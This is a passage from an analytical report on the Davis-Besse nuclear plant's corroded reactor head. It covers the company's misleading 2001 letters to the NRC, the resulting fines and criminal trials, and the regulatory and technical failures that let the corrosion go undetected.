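The NRC's bulletin of August 2001 asked each company to describe its inspections of the past four years, including anything that limited access to the bare metal of the head. Siemaszko, who drafted the answer for Davis-Besse, first wrote that staff had inspected 95 percent of the nozzles in 2000. Goyal questioned this, and Siemaszko changed it to a "majority". When Rodney Cook, the contractor coordinating the reply, asked what that meant, Siemaszko put the figure at 90 percent. Goyal objected again, but he signed the approval sheet for the finished letter. He later testified that he had been uncomfortable approving it because it misrepresented how thorough the inspections had been.

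The company sent that letter on 4 September and several more by the end of November. The statements below come from the facts it accepted in 2006 and from the evidence at Geisen's trial.

| Letter (2001) | What the company wrote | What its records and tapes showed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 September | It inspected the head in accordance with its boric acid procedure | Goyal had reported in 1996 that staff could not fully carry out the procedure |
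| 17 October | Staff inspected the entire head in 1996 | The 1996 tape showed that the small openings made this impossible |
| 30 October | Staff cleaned the head in 2000 to allow a good inspection in 2002 | Substantial deposits remained, which a consultant's letter had described in September 2001 |
| 30 October, with photographs | The pictures were "representative" of the head | The tapes showed much larger piles of acid |
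| 1 November | Staff inspected all but four nozzles in 1996 | The 1996 tape contradicted this too |

The company also told the NRC that the 1996 tape had no narration to identify where each view was. But Goyal had narrated it, using the numbered bolt holes around the rim to describe where the camera was.

For the trial, Melvin Holmberg, an NRC inspector, mapped the head and reviewed the tapes nozzle by nozzle. He counted how many of the 69 nozzles were visible at all, and how many were visible clearly enough for the examination the bulletin required.

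| Outage | Nozzles the company said it had viewed | Visible on the tapes | Visible well enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 65 | 51 | 28 |
| 1998 | 50 | 43 | 18 |
| 2000 | 45 | 23 | 5 |

The difference for 1998 is small enough to be a matter of judgement about what counts as viewing a nozzle. The 2000 figures are harder to defend. But the 1996 figure mattered most, because the company had used it to calculate that the plant was safe. The company argued that if nearly all the nozzles were sound in May 1996, a crack could not have begun before then and would take seven and a half years to grow beyond a safe size.

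The company turned to the 1996 inspection because its first argument had failed. On 11 October, Geisen and other managers showed NRC staff a slide in which they stated that tapes from 1998 or 2000 confirmed that every nozzle was free of "popcorn" deposits, the small clumps of boric acid that had revealed the leaks at Oconee. Geisen realised after the meeting that those tapes did not cover the whole head. He decided to correct the error in later submissions and told Siemaszko to add 1996 to the table of results.

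On 8 November Geisen played parts of the tapes for NRC staff. Allen Hiser, who was there, testified that Geisen held the remote control, skipped forward and did not show the sections with large deposits. Hiser did not know whether this was intentional. By his account, Geisen also said that the tape from 2000 was "even worse", so he would not bother to show it. Geisen testified that he had played the whole 1996 tape.

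That remark is one sign that the deception was incomplete. Another is that the company admitted it had not seen the four nozzles at the centre of the head since 1996. Three of them had cracks right through the wall. The company argued that these four nozzles fitted so tightly that a leak would leave no deposit on top, so the lack of a clear view didn't matter. According to the NRC inspection team, this argument depended on calculated overlaps of no more than 0.000025 inches, but the manufacturing tolerances were more than ten times as large. The team called the conclusion unrealistic. The NRC could have found that weakness without seeing any hidden record.

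### The penalties and the trials

In April 2005 the NRC proposed a fine of $5.45 million, then its largest ever, which the company paid. The main grounds included the company's failure to carry out its programmes for controlling boric acid and correcting problems at the plant.

In an agreement with the Department of Justice on 20 January 2006, the company admitted that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly made false representations to the NRC between 3 September and 28 November 2001. It agreed to pay $28 million, including $4.35 million for community projects, and could not deduct the sum from its taxes or recover it through regulated electricity rates. In return, the department agreed not to prosecute the company if it kept to the terms until the end of the year. The department's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (2006) described the penalty as reflecting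 the revenue the company had gained by misleading the NRC and delaying the inspections.

A grand jury indicted Geisen, Siemaszko and Cook the day before. One count accused them of concealing material facts about the head and its past inspections, and the others concerned false statements in particular letters. The US attorney, Gregory White, said there was not enough evidence to charge more senior company officials. Goyal and three other employees signed agreements that spared them prosecution.

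| Person | Criminal case | NRC ban from licensed work |
|---|---|---|
| David Geisen, engineering manager | Guilty on three counts; three years' probation, a $7,500 fine and 200 hours of community service | Five years; the licensing board set it aside |
| Andrew Siemaszko, systems engineer | Guilty on three counts; three years' probation and a $4,500 fine | Five years; he accepted it in a settlement |
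| Rodney Cook, contractor | Not guilty | None recorded |
| Steven Moffitt and Dale Miller, employees | Not among those indicted | Five years; both reached settlements |

Geisen and Cook stood trial together in October 2007. Siemaszko's trial came later, although the NRC digest gives one date for all three verdicts. The main issue at his trial was whether he had the intent that the crime requires, according to the appeals court ruling quoted in *Nuclear Regs, False Statements, and Boric Acid Corrosion* (2010). The court upheld Geisen's and Siemaszko's convictions on 15 July 2010.

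The company had dismissed both Siemaszko and Goyal in September 2002 for their part in the letters. Both engineers had asked for better access to the reactor head, and Siemaszko had tried to stop the reactor from restarting with acid on it. Dishonesty alone doesn't explain their conduct very well, because they had recorded the problem inside the company, then helped to send the NRC a more favourable account when their managers wanted the plant to stay open.

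### Why two tribunals disagreed about Geisen

Geisen did not dispute at trial that the statements were false. He said he had not known this at the time and had relied on the people who carried out the inspections, and the jury had to decide whether to believe him.

Some of the evidence against Geisen was documentary. He had read and overruled Siemaszko's hold in 2000. In June 2001 he had approved a memorandum in which Goyal acknowledged that boric acid had impeded a detailed inspection the year before. Goyal had also sent him emails about the need to clean the head. The evidence about the tapes was less certain. John Martin, a former NRC investigator, testified from his handwritten notes that Geisen had admitted viewing them in August 2001. Geisen denied reviewing them before he wrote the photo captions.

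The jury convicted Geisen, and the trial judge let the verdict stand but called it "a close case". An NRC licensing board, a panel of administrative judges, heard much the same dispute when he challenged his ban from the industry. In August 2009 the board set the ban aside because the NRC's staff had not shown by a preponderance of the evidence that he knew the information was false. The NRC's commissioners upheld the board's decision on 27 August 2010, according to the NRC's *Commission Orders for 2010* (2010), six weeks after the appeals court upheld his conviction.

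The standard of proof can't explain why the NRC's staff lost after prosecutors had won. The staff needed only a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that its claims were more likely than not to be true, which is easier to establish than guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

A better explanation is that the jury could convict Geisen either if he knew the statements were false or if he was aware of a high probability that they were false and deliberately avoided finding out. Prosecutors pointed to his own account that he had written captions about the condition of the acid from memory, without watching the tapes or asking the engineers again. That evidence supported deliberate ignorance even if the jurors accepted that he had not known the truth. The board's decision depended on whether he had acted knowingly. The verdict doesn't show which ground the jury relied on, so the two decisions may be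 compatible.

The two tribunals may also have reached different judgements about his honesty. NRC staff asked the board to treat the conviction as settling the question, but the board made its own finding. The appeals court did not decide which judgement was right. It considered only whether any rational jury could have convicted on the evidence, without reweighing that evidence or reassessing the witnesses.

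One of the three appeal judges, Gilbert Merritt, wanted a new trial for a different reason. Prosecutors had offered Geisen an agreement like those signed by witnesses against him, and he had refused it. The jury heard about the witnesses' negotiations but not about Geisen's refusal. Merritt thought the refusal might have persuaded some jurors that Geisen believed he was innocent.

All this leaves real doubt about what Geisen knew, but the company almost certainly misinformed the NRC. The company accepted that it had, and Geisen agreed that the statements were false.

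### How much the concealment explains

The company sent the first false letter on 4 September 2001, and the reactor shut down on 16 February 2002. If the company had been honest from the first letter, the NRC might have forced an inspection up to five and a half months earlier. But the corrosion had been under way for years, and most of the steel had probably gone before that letter was sent. The deception of 2001 also cannot explain why inspectors missed the problem in 1998 or 2000.

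For those earlier years, the company's internal records disclosed more than its letters. In his 1996 report, Goyal estimated that he had seen little more than half the head, acknowledged that staff had not followed the boric acid procedure in the previous outage, and raised the possibility that the deposits came from a cracked nozzle. The 1998 report described an uneven layer of acid over most of the head and cited the 1996 report. Resident inspectors were entitled to read both. The volume of paperwork made such reports easy to miss, but the company had not hidden them, and both residents had reviewed the April 2000 report.

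The NRC could have found that the letters were misleading by checking them against the same records. In the letter of 4 September, the company claimed to follow a procedure that its own engineer, Goyal, had said in his 1996 report it could not fully carry out. The resident inspectors had the easiest access to that report.

Other material was much harder for the inspectors to obtain. They had no routine reason to see Goyal's emails, the June 2001 memorandum or the consultant's letter. They could have asked to watch the inspection tapes, but had no reason to unless they already doubted the written account. The argument that the company misled the inspectors is strongest for the end of the 2000 outage, when its paperwork wrongly recorded the head as clean. The prosecutions did not settle whether anyone intended to mislead the inspectors in 2000, because the charges concerned the company's dealings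 with the NRC in 2001.

The ten acts listed under the concealment count concerned how much of the reactor head the company's staff had inspected and how well they had cleaned it. Staff misled the NRC about how little they knew. None of the acts involved knowledge of the cavity, and nothing else in the charges suggests that staff had found the damage and kept it secret.

This makes it hard to argue that no inspector could have succeeded. To make progress, a resident inspector had to find out how much of the head anyone had seen, not uncover a secret about corroded steel. Goyal had written down the answer in 1996 and was still objecting to inflated figures in August 2001. If a resident had asked him in the years between, he might well have answered truthfully.

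## The view that the NRC failed to combine what it knew

The resident inspectors knew about the leakage, the clogged filters and the rust without relying on the company to disclose them, and had written about all three in 1999. The NRC task force based its main criticism of the agency on this, concluding that the NRC "failed to integrate known or available information" when it assessed safety at Davis-Besse.

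The task force believed that by the spring of 2000 the resident inspectors knew most, and perhaps all, of what was needed to connect the leak, the rust and the acid on the vessel head. In its view, the NRC failed because the facts, or their meaning, were lost between the people who observed them and the people who assessed the plant.

### From the inspection reports to the assessment

The resident inspectors reported every six weeks. Five consecutive reports, covering 13 February to 13 September 1999, dealt with the leakage. They described the leak rate, the clogged filters on the radiation monitors and what the company planned to do. After a maintenance outage in May, the inspectors wrote that the leak rate had fallen but that the filters were still clogging, now with a dark material, mainly iron oxide. In the last of the five reports, they noted that nobody had found the source of the rust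 and that the company intended to search the containment building thoroughly during the 2000 refueling outage.

These reports were mostly descriptive, and the inspectors did not discuss the safety implications of steel corroding in a building where coolant was still leaking. According to GAO, they called the filter trouble a "distraction to plant personnel" and judged that the company's work in the May outage had reduced the leak effectively.

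Region III kept a plant issues matrix, a running list of inspection points that it used to assess each plant. The five reports led to two entries. One credited the company with shutting down early for the May outage, and the other with searching aggressively for the cause of the clogged filters. No entry mentioned the iron oxide or that the search had failed, so anyone relying on the list would have thought the company was handling a minor problem well.

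The entries came largely from the summaries at the front of inspection reports, and these summaries could be misleading. During the December 1998 inspection, an inspector's questions about a leaking valve led the company to a second leak. This was some of the best questioning by an NRC inspector at the plant, but in its summary the NRC left it out and praised the company for its efforts to minimise the leak.

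The next stage was the plant performance review, which Region III used to assess Davis-Besse until the Reactor Oversight Process replaced it in April 2000. In the review that ended on 31 January 1999, the region's staff noted that unidentified leakage was more than half the permitted amount and that the air coolers needed regular cleaning. They recommended no inspection of either, and the March letter giving the company the results mentioned neither. The following review covered the whole period of the five inspection reports but contained nothing about the leakage, the coolers, the filters or the rust.

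After April 2000, the inspection reports also stopped covering coolant leakage and boric acid. GAO explained that under the new process inspectors could report only issues of more than minor significance, and that a leak within the licence limit did not qualify. The NRC recorded numerous findings at Davis-Besse in the lowest category, green, but none concerned leakage or boric acid.

### What the managers heard

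The residents also passed on much of the information in conversations with the branch chief who supervised them, and he wrote what he learned about the state of the plant in a daily logbook. The task force examined the log from December 1998 to February 2002 and found many entries about workers entering the containment building to clean the coolers and about monitors taken out of service for new filters.

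The branch chief said he normally raised most such matters at Region III's daily staff meeting. The regional administrator, his deputy, the division managers and the first-line supervisors routinely attended, and headquarters staff joined by telephone. The leakage or its effects came up often over about three years. Yet when the task force interviewed the senior managers, one remembered the clogged filters because they had repeatedly put the plant under a deadline to shut down. Another remembered a briefing about the coolers before a site visit, and the rest recalled nothing about either problem.

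Their poor recall is not very surprising. The meeting covered all the region's plants, and its format had changed since its written procedure was last revised in 1994, so the procedure had no guidance on what people should report in the new format. A manager who heard that workers were cleaning the coolers again was hearing about a routine job, and probably nobody had asked him to decide anything.

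A second branch chief in the same region supervised the specialists who oversaw the company's vessel head inspections in the 2000 outage. GAO reported that he told the inspector general he had not known about the boric acid leakage or its effects on the coolers and filters. He said he might have sent inspectors to look into these problems if someone had asked his staff to do so. The failure to pass on information mattered here because he had the right specialists and they were going to the plant anyway.

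The first branch chief did ask about the leakage when he visited. Company staff told him that it came from flanges and from a relief valve on the pressurizer, the tank that controls the coolant's pressure. But the relief valve let out steam, which carries much less boron than the liquid coolant, so it was a poor explanation for so much boric acid. The task force found no evidence that anyone at the NRC had considered this. Company staff also found no leaks when they examined the flanges in May 1999.

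The headquarters project manager for Davis-Besse in 1999 often joined the branch's morning calls. The manager knew that boric acid was building up on the coolers and that the company was looking for leaks, but did not know about the filters and assumed that regional staff were watching the search.

That gap directly affected a licensing decision in 1999, when the company asked the NRC to relax the licence requirements for the radiation monitors, which were used partly to detect coolant leaks. Under the existing rule, the company faced a six-hour shutdown deadline if one set of monitors failed while the other was out of service. Clogged filters had already caused this at least twice. The NRC granted the change on 16 November 1999, about two months after the period covered by the residents' fifth report. Its written evaluation did not mention the condition of the monitors. Headquarters instructions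 told project managers to seek information from the resident inspectors when they reviewed such requests, and a single question to the site office would probably have revealed the problem.

Of the examples in the task force's account, this one best supports its view, because nobody needed to understand corrosion to connect the facts. Inspectors on site knew that boric acid and rust were disabling the monitors while headquarters was deciding how often the monitors had to work.

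### A threshold, a sample and a procedure nobody had to use

Under the Reactor Oversight Process, companies also reported performance indicators, including one for coolant leakage. This indicator turned from green to white, prompting extra inspection, when leakage passed half the licence limit, or 0.5 gpm of unidentified leakage at Davis-Besse. The plant had reached 0.8 gpm in 1999, before the indicator existed, but by April 2000 the rate was back below 0.3 gpm, so the indicator stayed green until the shutdown in 2002.

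A fixed threshold cannot show that a plant's leakage has departed from its own normal rate. According to GAO, unidentified leakage at Davis-Besse was about 0.06 gallons per minute or less from 1995 to mid-1998, and between 0.15 and 0.25 after the repairs of 1999. The plant was rated green even though its unidentified leakage was at least two and a half times the earlier rate.

Lowering the threshold would not have been an easy fix. The calculated leak rate varies from day to day and is sometimes negative, so a very low threshold would produce many false alarms. The company later calculated that the cracked nozzle beside the cavity had leaked about 0.025 gpm, a twentieth of the rate needed to turn the indicator white. A rule based on the change from the plant's usual rate could have led the NRC to demand a better search, though it could not have identified the nozzle as the source.

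The NRC also inspected how well the company found and corrected its own problems. It did so in August 1998, before most of the signs had appeared, and not again until February 2001. In those two and a half years, the company cleaned the coolers more than 20 times, a laboratory identified the rust, and staff found the red-brown deposits on the head.

The 2001 team used a list of brief summaries to choose which condition reports to study. The summary of Condition Report 2000-0782 was a single line stating that an inspection of the reactor flange had indicated boric acid coming from the openings above it. It omitted the acid's colour, its thickness and the estimate of 15 gallons, and the team chose other reports. The task force accepted that inspectors could not read thousands of full descriptions during such a visit.

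Before these inspections, the branch chief and other managers also routinely suggested problem areas to the team, but this time nobody suggested the leakage or the boric acid on the head. The branch chief, who had been writing about the leakage in his logbook for more than two years, told the task force that he had not considered it significant enough.

The NRC had a procedure for inspecting this kind of problem. Inspection Procedure 62001, issued in August 1991, covered how to check a company's programme for preventing boric acid corrosion, including its methods for finding leaks smaller than the licence limit. Its developers had recommended using it at every second refueling outage. The NRC instead put it on a list of procedures that each region could use if it saw a need, and the task force could not discover why. In ten years, inspectors used it at only 15 reactors. Some NRC staff said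 that the eight hours allotted for the inspection were too few, and the task force agreed after studying the programme at Davis-Besse.

The NRC cancelled the procedure on 17 September 2001 because inspectors rarely used it. The cancellation came six weeks after the agency's bulletin on nozzle cracking, and 13 days after the company had assured the NRC in writing that it inspected the head according to its own boric acid procedure.

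The changes of 2000 also removed a useful piece of general advice from the guidance for specialists who came to watch the company examine its welds. These specialists had been expected to look for boric acid, rust and water stains on their way through the plant, and to ask about what they saw. The removal can't explain the earlier misses, however, because the advice was in force during the 1998 outage. A specialist that year watched workers examine the head's bolt holes at about the time that others were cleaning the head, and he did not recall seeing any boric acid.

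### The pressurizer spray valve

Davis-Besse's handling of a leak in 1998 gave the NRC a better reason than any indicator to examine how the plant dealt with boric acid. That spring the company found that the leak had badly corroded parts of the pressurizer spray valve, which admits cooler water to the pressurizer to lower the pressure. The leak returned when the reactor restarted, and the company decided that it could accept it. The plant was out of operation three times that June and July, once after a tornado and twice for other work, but staff fitted a device for injecting sealant instead of repairing the leak.

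On later visits, workers noticed that some of the nuts holding the valve together were missing. The company shut the reactor down in October and found that boric acid had corroded three of the eight nuts. One had lost 30 percent of its metal, another 93 percent, and the third had dissolved completely. An engineer compared the acid piled against the containment wall to a sand dune.

The nuts had dissolved because someone had installed carbon steel ones where the design called for stainless steel. In August 1999 the NRC cited the company for poor control of materials and for failing to correct the problem effectively. The company promised to improve its boric acid programme and to train managers and technical staff.

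NRC guidance required inspectors to check that a company had carried out such promises before they closed a violation of this kind, but nobody did. Before the agency issued the violation, inspectors had reviewed the company's completed and planned actions, and they later reviewed the company's own reports on the event. Some Region III managers told the task force that this was enough, while others thought the region should have examined the results. Some also saw the case as a problem of wrongly supplied nuts rather than boric acid corrosion. That view missed the case's most useful lesson, which was that boric acid could also corrode the vessel head, since it too was made of carbon steel.

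A check would have found problems with both the training and the boric acid procedure. The training lasted an hour and missed some of the people who later worked on the reactor head. The course and its final test both covered the signs of corrosion, but some attendees still did not understand that red-brown boric acid meant the steel was corroding. The company had revised its boric acid procedure but had not added the nickel-alloy nozzles to the list of places likely to leak.

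The company's staff had recorded the right lesson from the valve. In a talk at an industry workshop in May 2001, one of its engineers listed among the mistakes a failure to recognise that red-brown deposits meant a major loss of metal. The reactor had by then been running for a year with red-brown deposits on its head.

The senior resident inspector had carried out the special inspection of the valve alone, without using Procedure 62001, and had come away with a favourable opinion of the company's boric acid programme, although no one at the NRC had tested the improvements to it. He told the task force that this opinion was one reason he had expected the company to deal properly with the acid on the head in 2000.

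### Vacancies, hours and more troubled plants

Region III was short of people when the signs appeared, both at the plant and in the branch that supervised it.

| Post | Vacant | At the plant during the vacancy |
|---|---|---|
| Senior project engineer | June 1997 to June 1998, except for one month | The 1998 refueling outage |
| One of the two resident posts | November 1998 to October 1999 | Most of the cooler cleanings; rust on the filters; the May 1999 outage |
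| Senior project engineer | September 1999 to May 2000 | The 2000 refueling outage |

The resident vacancy lasted so long because the senior resident moved to another site and the region's first choice to replace him fell through. The region then opened the job to competition, chose the remaining resident and had to fill his old post. Meanwhile, he covered the plant with visiting help and was the only inspector assigned to the spray valve case.

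In 1999, the NRC spent a little over half as many inspection hours at Davis-Besse as the average for single-reactor sites in the region. The task force found that the plant had also been below average in seven of the eight other years from 1993 to 2001. Some of this was deliberate, because the NRC gave fewer hours to plants with good ratings. But the shortfall was largest in 1999, when the problems with the coolers and filters were at their worst.

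The region was focused on three other sites, Clinton, LaSalle and D.C. Cook, which had reactors in long shutdowns over safety performance and each needed a special oversight panel. During the first vacancy for a senior project engineer, the Davis-Besse branch chief was also responsible for Clinton, which took up much of his time. No senior regional manager visited Davis-Besse in 1998. From July 1999 to February 2002, no senior manager from the division that supervised the residents went there, although NRC guidance called for a visit at least every two years. The regional administrator and a deputy director from another division each went twice.

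Two successive junior resident inspectors arrived without certification as reactor operations inspectors, and one of them later became the senior resident. Until they qualified, they could inspect only some areas, and the senior resident had to spend time training them. Region III's managers said that the alternative was to leave posts empty for longer. Certification would not have helped much with boric acid, because the NRC's qualification programme did not cover it. None of the inspectors the task force interviewed had been trained in boric acid corrosion or nozzle cracking.

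### How a good reputation reduced scrutiny

Nearly everyone the task force interviewed in Region III considered Davis-Besse a good performer, as did the resident inspectors and the project managers at headquarters. The plant had done well in its last full assessment under the NRC's older rating system, for the two years to January 1997.

Davis-Besse's good reputation affected decisions at each level. Regional staff spent most of their performance review meetings on troubled plants. Headquarters allowed high turnover among the plant's project managers, with nine people holding the job between 1990 and 2001, though NRC guidance recommended that each stay three to five years. The guidance also called for visits at least quarterly, but none of the three project managers assigned since 1999 visited the plant before the cavity was discovered. One explained that the plant was a good performer and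 that other work was more pressing.

A plant's reputation depends partly on how closely it has been inspected, which is a weakness in the otherwise sensible practice of sending inspectors where the known problems are. With fewer inspectors at Davis-Besse and less discussion of their findings, the NRC was less likely to learn anything that would lower the plant's rating, and the rating then justified the low level of inspection. A good reputation could also make an unexplained leak seem less serious. According to GAO, the agency believed that the company could or would resolve problems before they became serious. It did not consider the repeated cleaning of the coolers significant enough to require more inspections.

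Critics outside the agency thought the task force had been too gentle about this. The Nuclear Information and Resource Service (NIRS), a campaign group critical of the nuclear industry, argued in its *Comments of Nuclear Information and Resource Service* (2002) that the NRC had misjudged the competence of the company's managers and had misled members of the public who consulted its ratings. The group complained that the task force had not interviewed NIRS or the Union of Concerned Scientists. This omission matters more for the late 2001 decision, on which NIRS had obtained internal documents, than for the handling of the earlier inspection reports.

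NIRS had a stronger point about managers. The companies that ran Davis-Besse and other troubled plants had replaced managers as part of fixing the problems, but the task force proposed no such changes at the NRC. Saying that the agency failed to integrate information leaves open who should have done it, though some of the people can be identified, at least by position. The branch chief knew about the leakage for years and did not direct anyone to pursue it, and the managers above him heard about it at their own meeting. But they were following the agency's priorities, and replacing them would not have changed the rules that kept the plant's rating green.

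### Whether more staff or better summaries would have been enough

Staff shortages explain less of the failure than the table of vacancies suggests. The residents wrote their five reports on the leakage in 1999, when the plant had one resident and the fewest inspection hours, so the shortage did not stop them from noticing it. In April 2000 both resident posts were filled, but the deposits on the head still led to no inspection. GAO doubted that inspectors would have pursued the signs aggressively even with every post filled, because a plant is so large that they must choose what to examine. Extra hours would probably have gone to whatever the region already thought important.

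Better summaries would have faced the same difficulty. A fuller entry for Condition Report 2000-0782 had a real chance of catching the attention of someone on the 2001 team, because its members had not been familiar with the leak for as long as the residents had. But the full report had not prompted an inspection either. The inspector general found that both residents had reviewed it, though according to GAO neither recalled seeing it. One of them said he had quite possibly read it but would have relied on the company's plan to clean the head. The branch chief did not need a summary, because he heard about the leakage directly from the residents. Region III staff told the task force that they had not considered the signs a potentially significant safety issue, because the leak was below the limit and the company had plausible explanations.

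Much of the information reached people with the authority to act, and they judged it unimportant. This weakens the idea that it simply got lost.

The task force's view is right in a narrower form, because the way the NRC handled information helped to produce that judgement. At each stage, staff decided whether a single item was important enough to pass on. They treated a leak below the limit as too minor, dirty coolers as a maintenance job and clogged filters as a nuisance. The items were significant in combination, so by discarding them one at a time the agency lost the evidence it needed to recognize the problem. Someone who saw them all together could have asked where the rust was coming from without knowing anything about nozzles.

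In September 1999 the NRC's resident inspectors recorded that the source of the rust was unknown and that the company would search for it during the next outage. The company had listed a plan for that search among its corrective actions. When the task force later asked for evidence of it, the company could show little beyond the routine inspections it made in every outage. No NRC inspector had followed up. The regional office could have treated the source of the rust as an open question that the company had to answer before restarting the reactor. It would have needed to note the date of the outage, but it would not have needed more staff or a better database.

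The company would probably have answered that the flanges were leaking, and an inspector could have accepted this, as others had before. To reject that explanation, he would have had to suspect the vessel head. NRC officials who had overseen the plant told GAO that the head was "not on the radar screen" and that they would not have suspected it or the nozzles, because nobody had told them that either could be a problem.

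## The view that everyone relied on the same wrong technical belief

The NRC officials who never suspected a problem with the vessel head had a technical reason for ignoring it. Since 1993 the agency and the industry had agreed on what would happen if a nozzle cracked, and their shared view implied that boric acid on a hot head was messy but fairly harmless. If everyone judged the acid by this mistaken standard, even a more diligent inspector could have reached the wrong answer.

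The NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force Meeting* (2002), a set of preliminary notes from August of that year, records that NRC staff believed dry boric acid was not corrosive. If a resident inspector had taken the photographs of red-brown acid to a specialist at headquarters in April 2000, the specialist could have replied that the head ran at more than 500°F, that acid dries at that temperature, and that dry acid removes less than a fiftieth of an inch of steel in a year. Industry studies and a formal NRC evaluation would have supported him. The reactor would then have restarted even though the inspector had followed the matter up properly.

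### What people expected a leaking nozzle to do

People expected boric acid from leaking coolant to stay dry on the hot reactor head. They thought it would do serious damage only during outages, when the head cooled below 212°F and the acid could dissolve. If a leak did corrode the head while the reactor was running, they expected it to also leave a large pile of acid on top, which workers would find during an inspection walk, known as a walkdown, before the steel lost its safety margin.

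The assumption about detection mattered most, because detection was supposed to make up for any error about the chemistry. It also depended on people at each plant doing the walkdowns well.

### The agreement of November 1993

The walkdowns dated from March 1988, when the NRC wrote to every operator of a pressurized water reactor. *Boric Acid Corrosion of Carbon Steel Reactor Pressure Boundary Components* (1988), usually called Generic Letter 88-05, described five plants where leaking coolant had corroded steel parts. The NRC asked each company to confirm under oath that it had a programme for finding leaks below the licence limit, assessing the damage and preventing a repeat. It did not ask to see the programmes, but told the companies to keep records that inspectors could examine.

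In 1991 a cracked nozzle leaked during a pressure test at Bugey 3, a French reactor. The NRC drew up an action plan and reviewed safety assessments from the owners groups, associations of companies whose reactors came from the same maker. According to the NRC task force, the group for Babcock & Wilcox reactors expected cracks to run along the nozzle and take at least six years to get through its wall. It expected the leaking coolant to then leave a large amount of boric acid on the head. The group accepted that the acid could start to corrode the steel, but predicted that the head would take another six years to fall below the limits in the engineering code.

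The NRC agreed in a safety evaluation dated 19 November 1993. Its staff concluded that the walkdowns would reveal a leaking nozzle, and that a plant could run for one more cycle with an undetected leak without a significant safety problem. However, they reserved judgement on cracks running around a nozzle, and recommended that the industry consider equipment for detecting leaks far smaller than 1 gpm. A 1994 NRC technical report described a monitoring system that could detect a leak of 0.001 gpm by measuring radioactive nitrogen, but no US plant installed one. The nozzle beside the Davis-Besse cavity leaked an estimated 0.025 gpm, 25 times the rate that such a system could detect.

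The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation* (2008), a brochure about the lessons of the case, acknowledges that the NRC and the industry had considered the possibility of a corroded vessel head in 1993, nine years before workers found one. The mistake in 1993 was about how quickly the steel would corrode and how easily someone would notice.

### From Generic Letter 97-01 to Oconee

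The first American inspections seemed to support the agreement. In 1994 three plants tested their nozzles with eddy currents, an electrical method that can find a crack before it leaks. One nozzle at Oconee 2 had very shallow cracks, one at D.C. Cook 2 had three cracks well within acceptable limits, and Point Beach 1 had none. In March 1996 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, told the NRC that corrosion from a leaking nozzle would take more than six years to affect the head's safety margins. The institute concluded that nozzle cracking was mainly an economic issue.

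The NRC disagreed about the economics but responded with another request for information. In Generic Letter 97-01, issued on 1 April 1997, it asked the companies how they planned to monitor nozzle cracking and whether they intended to use non-visual tests. The owners groups replied on behalf of their members and ranked the plants by how likely their nozzles were to crack. The industry then proposed a programme in which eddy-current tests were voluntary, and the NRC accepted it. In November 1999 the agency closed the matter for Davis-Besse with a letter based on a standard form. The company did not plan a detailed nozzle inspection until 2002.

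The Babcock & Wilcox group expected its members to look closely at the head and to remove acid left by flange leaks, so that a leaking nozzle would be visible. But according to the NRC task force, the group did not mention these expectations in its reply to the NRC or check whether its members met them. An engineer at Davis-Besse had already asked in 1994 whether the company had been wrong to close its commitment on nozzle inspections. The company decided its ordinary walkdowns were enough, because the NRC had only recommended a closer look.

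The cracks that ran around several nozzles at Oconee 3 in the spring of 2001 were of a kind the industry had considered improbable. The NRC expressed concern in Bulletin 2001-01 that a nozzle might break off, and its instructions to inspectors for following up the bulletin did not cover boric acid.

The other discoveries of 2001 may have strengthened the belief about corrosion. A survey attached to the task force's report, the NRC's *Primary System Leakage and Boric Acid Corrosion Operating Experience*, lists about two dozen nozzles with through-wall cracks at other Babcock & Wilcox reactors between December 2000 and November 2001. None of those leaks had caused significant corrosion. At Oconee, however, people could see small clumps of acid around the leaking nozzles. The experience there was reassuring about heads that people could inspect, but it was weak evidence about a head with years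 of acid packed around its central nozzles.

Staff at the NRC and Davis-Besse also believed that nozzles near the edge of the head were more likely to crack, because the stresses there were greater. Some company staff therefore thought it acceptable to leave acid in the middle. The survey eventually showed the opposite, with cracks in 14 percent of the nozzles in the two innermost rows, compared with 5 to 9 percent in the other three. Most of those figures came too late for the April 2000 outage, but the NRC's 1994 technical report had already indicated that the outer nozzles were not more susceptible.

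### What laboratories and other plants had found

The NRC had published evidence against the belief before it accepted the industry's assessments. Its *Information Notice No. 86-108, Supplement 2* (1987) reported tests by the reactor maker Westinghouse in which wet boric acid removed about 0.4 inches of carbon steel a month, or 4.8 inches a year. In one test, Westinghouse dripped acid onto a mock-up of the joint between a control rod nozzle and the head, and the steel corroded at about the same rate.

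In Generic Letter 88-05, the NRC reported these results alongside the rate for dry crystals at 500°F, which was only 0.8 to 1.6 mils a month, and added that the crystals were "not completely benign". Westinghouse had run the wet tests at about 200°F, so a reader could dismiss them as irrelevant to a much hotter reactor head. The NRC had partly answered that objection in a 1986 notice, summarised in the task force's survey. It accepted that a hot, dry surface would corrode slowly, but reported rates above an inch a year where steam from a leak had kept the steel wet.

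Tests in the early 1990s came closer to the conditions at a leaking nozzle. According to the NRC task force, these tests showed that a leak too small for a plant's instruments to measure could corrode steel at around 4 inches a year. They also showed that the fastest corrosion could occur below the surface of the head, where a worker looking from above might not see it.

Leaks at other plants had already damaged vessel heads or the parts around them:

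- At Turkey Point 4 in Florida, workers found more than 500 pounds of boric acid on the head in March 1987. It had badly corroded three of the bolts that held the head down. The NRC alerted other operators the next month in the NRC's *Information Notice No. 86-108, Supplement 1* (1987).
- At Salem 2 in New Jersey, workers found a pile of rust-coloured acid three feet by five feet and a foot high in August 1987. Beneath it were nine pits in the head. The leak had never exceeded 0.4 gpm, and radioactivity in the containment air had risen before the shutdown.
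- At Calvert Cliffs 2 in Maryland, leaks around heater tubes corroded the steel of the pressurizer, another hot vessel. The tubes passed through sleeves of Alloy 600, the same metal as the Davis-Besse nozzles.

The Salem case closely resembled Davis-Besse, with rust-coloured boric acid, a leak within the licence limit and a warning sign in the containment air. But Salem's deepest pit was less than half an inch deep, and the head still met the engineering code. An engineer could have taken the case as evidence that acid attacks a vessel head, or as proof that people find the damage in time.

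The clearest warning about this reasoning came from Calvert Cliffs 1. In June 1993 its operator found leaking instrument flanges and put off repairing them, assuming that they were at about 500°F and that the acid would dry and do little harm. By February 1994 the acid had badly corroded several nuts and destroyed one. When staff measured the flanges, they found temperatures between 160 and 295°F. The NRC's *Information Notice 86-108, Supplement 3* (1995) described the case to every operator of a pressurized water reactor and warned that corrosion damage was hard to predict. But the agency said this was particularly true of parts away from the reactor's heat, such as insulated flanges and valves, so a reader could still have treated the vessel head as an exception.

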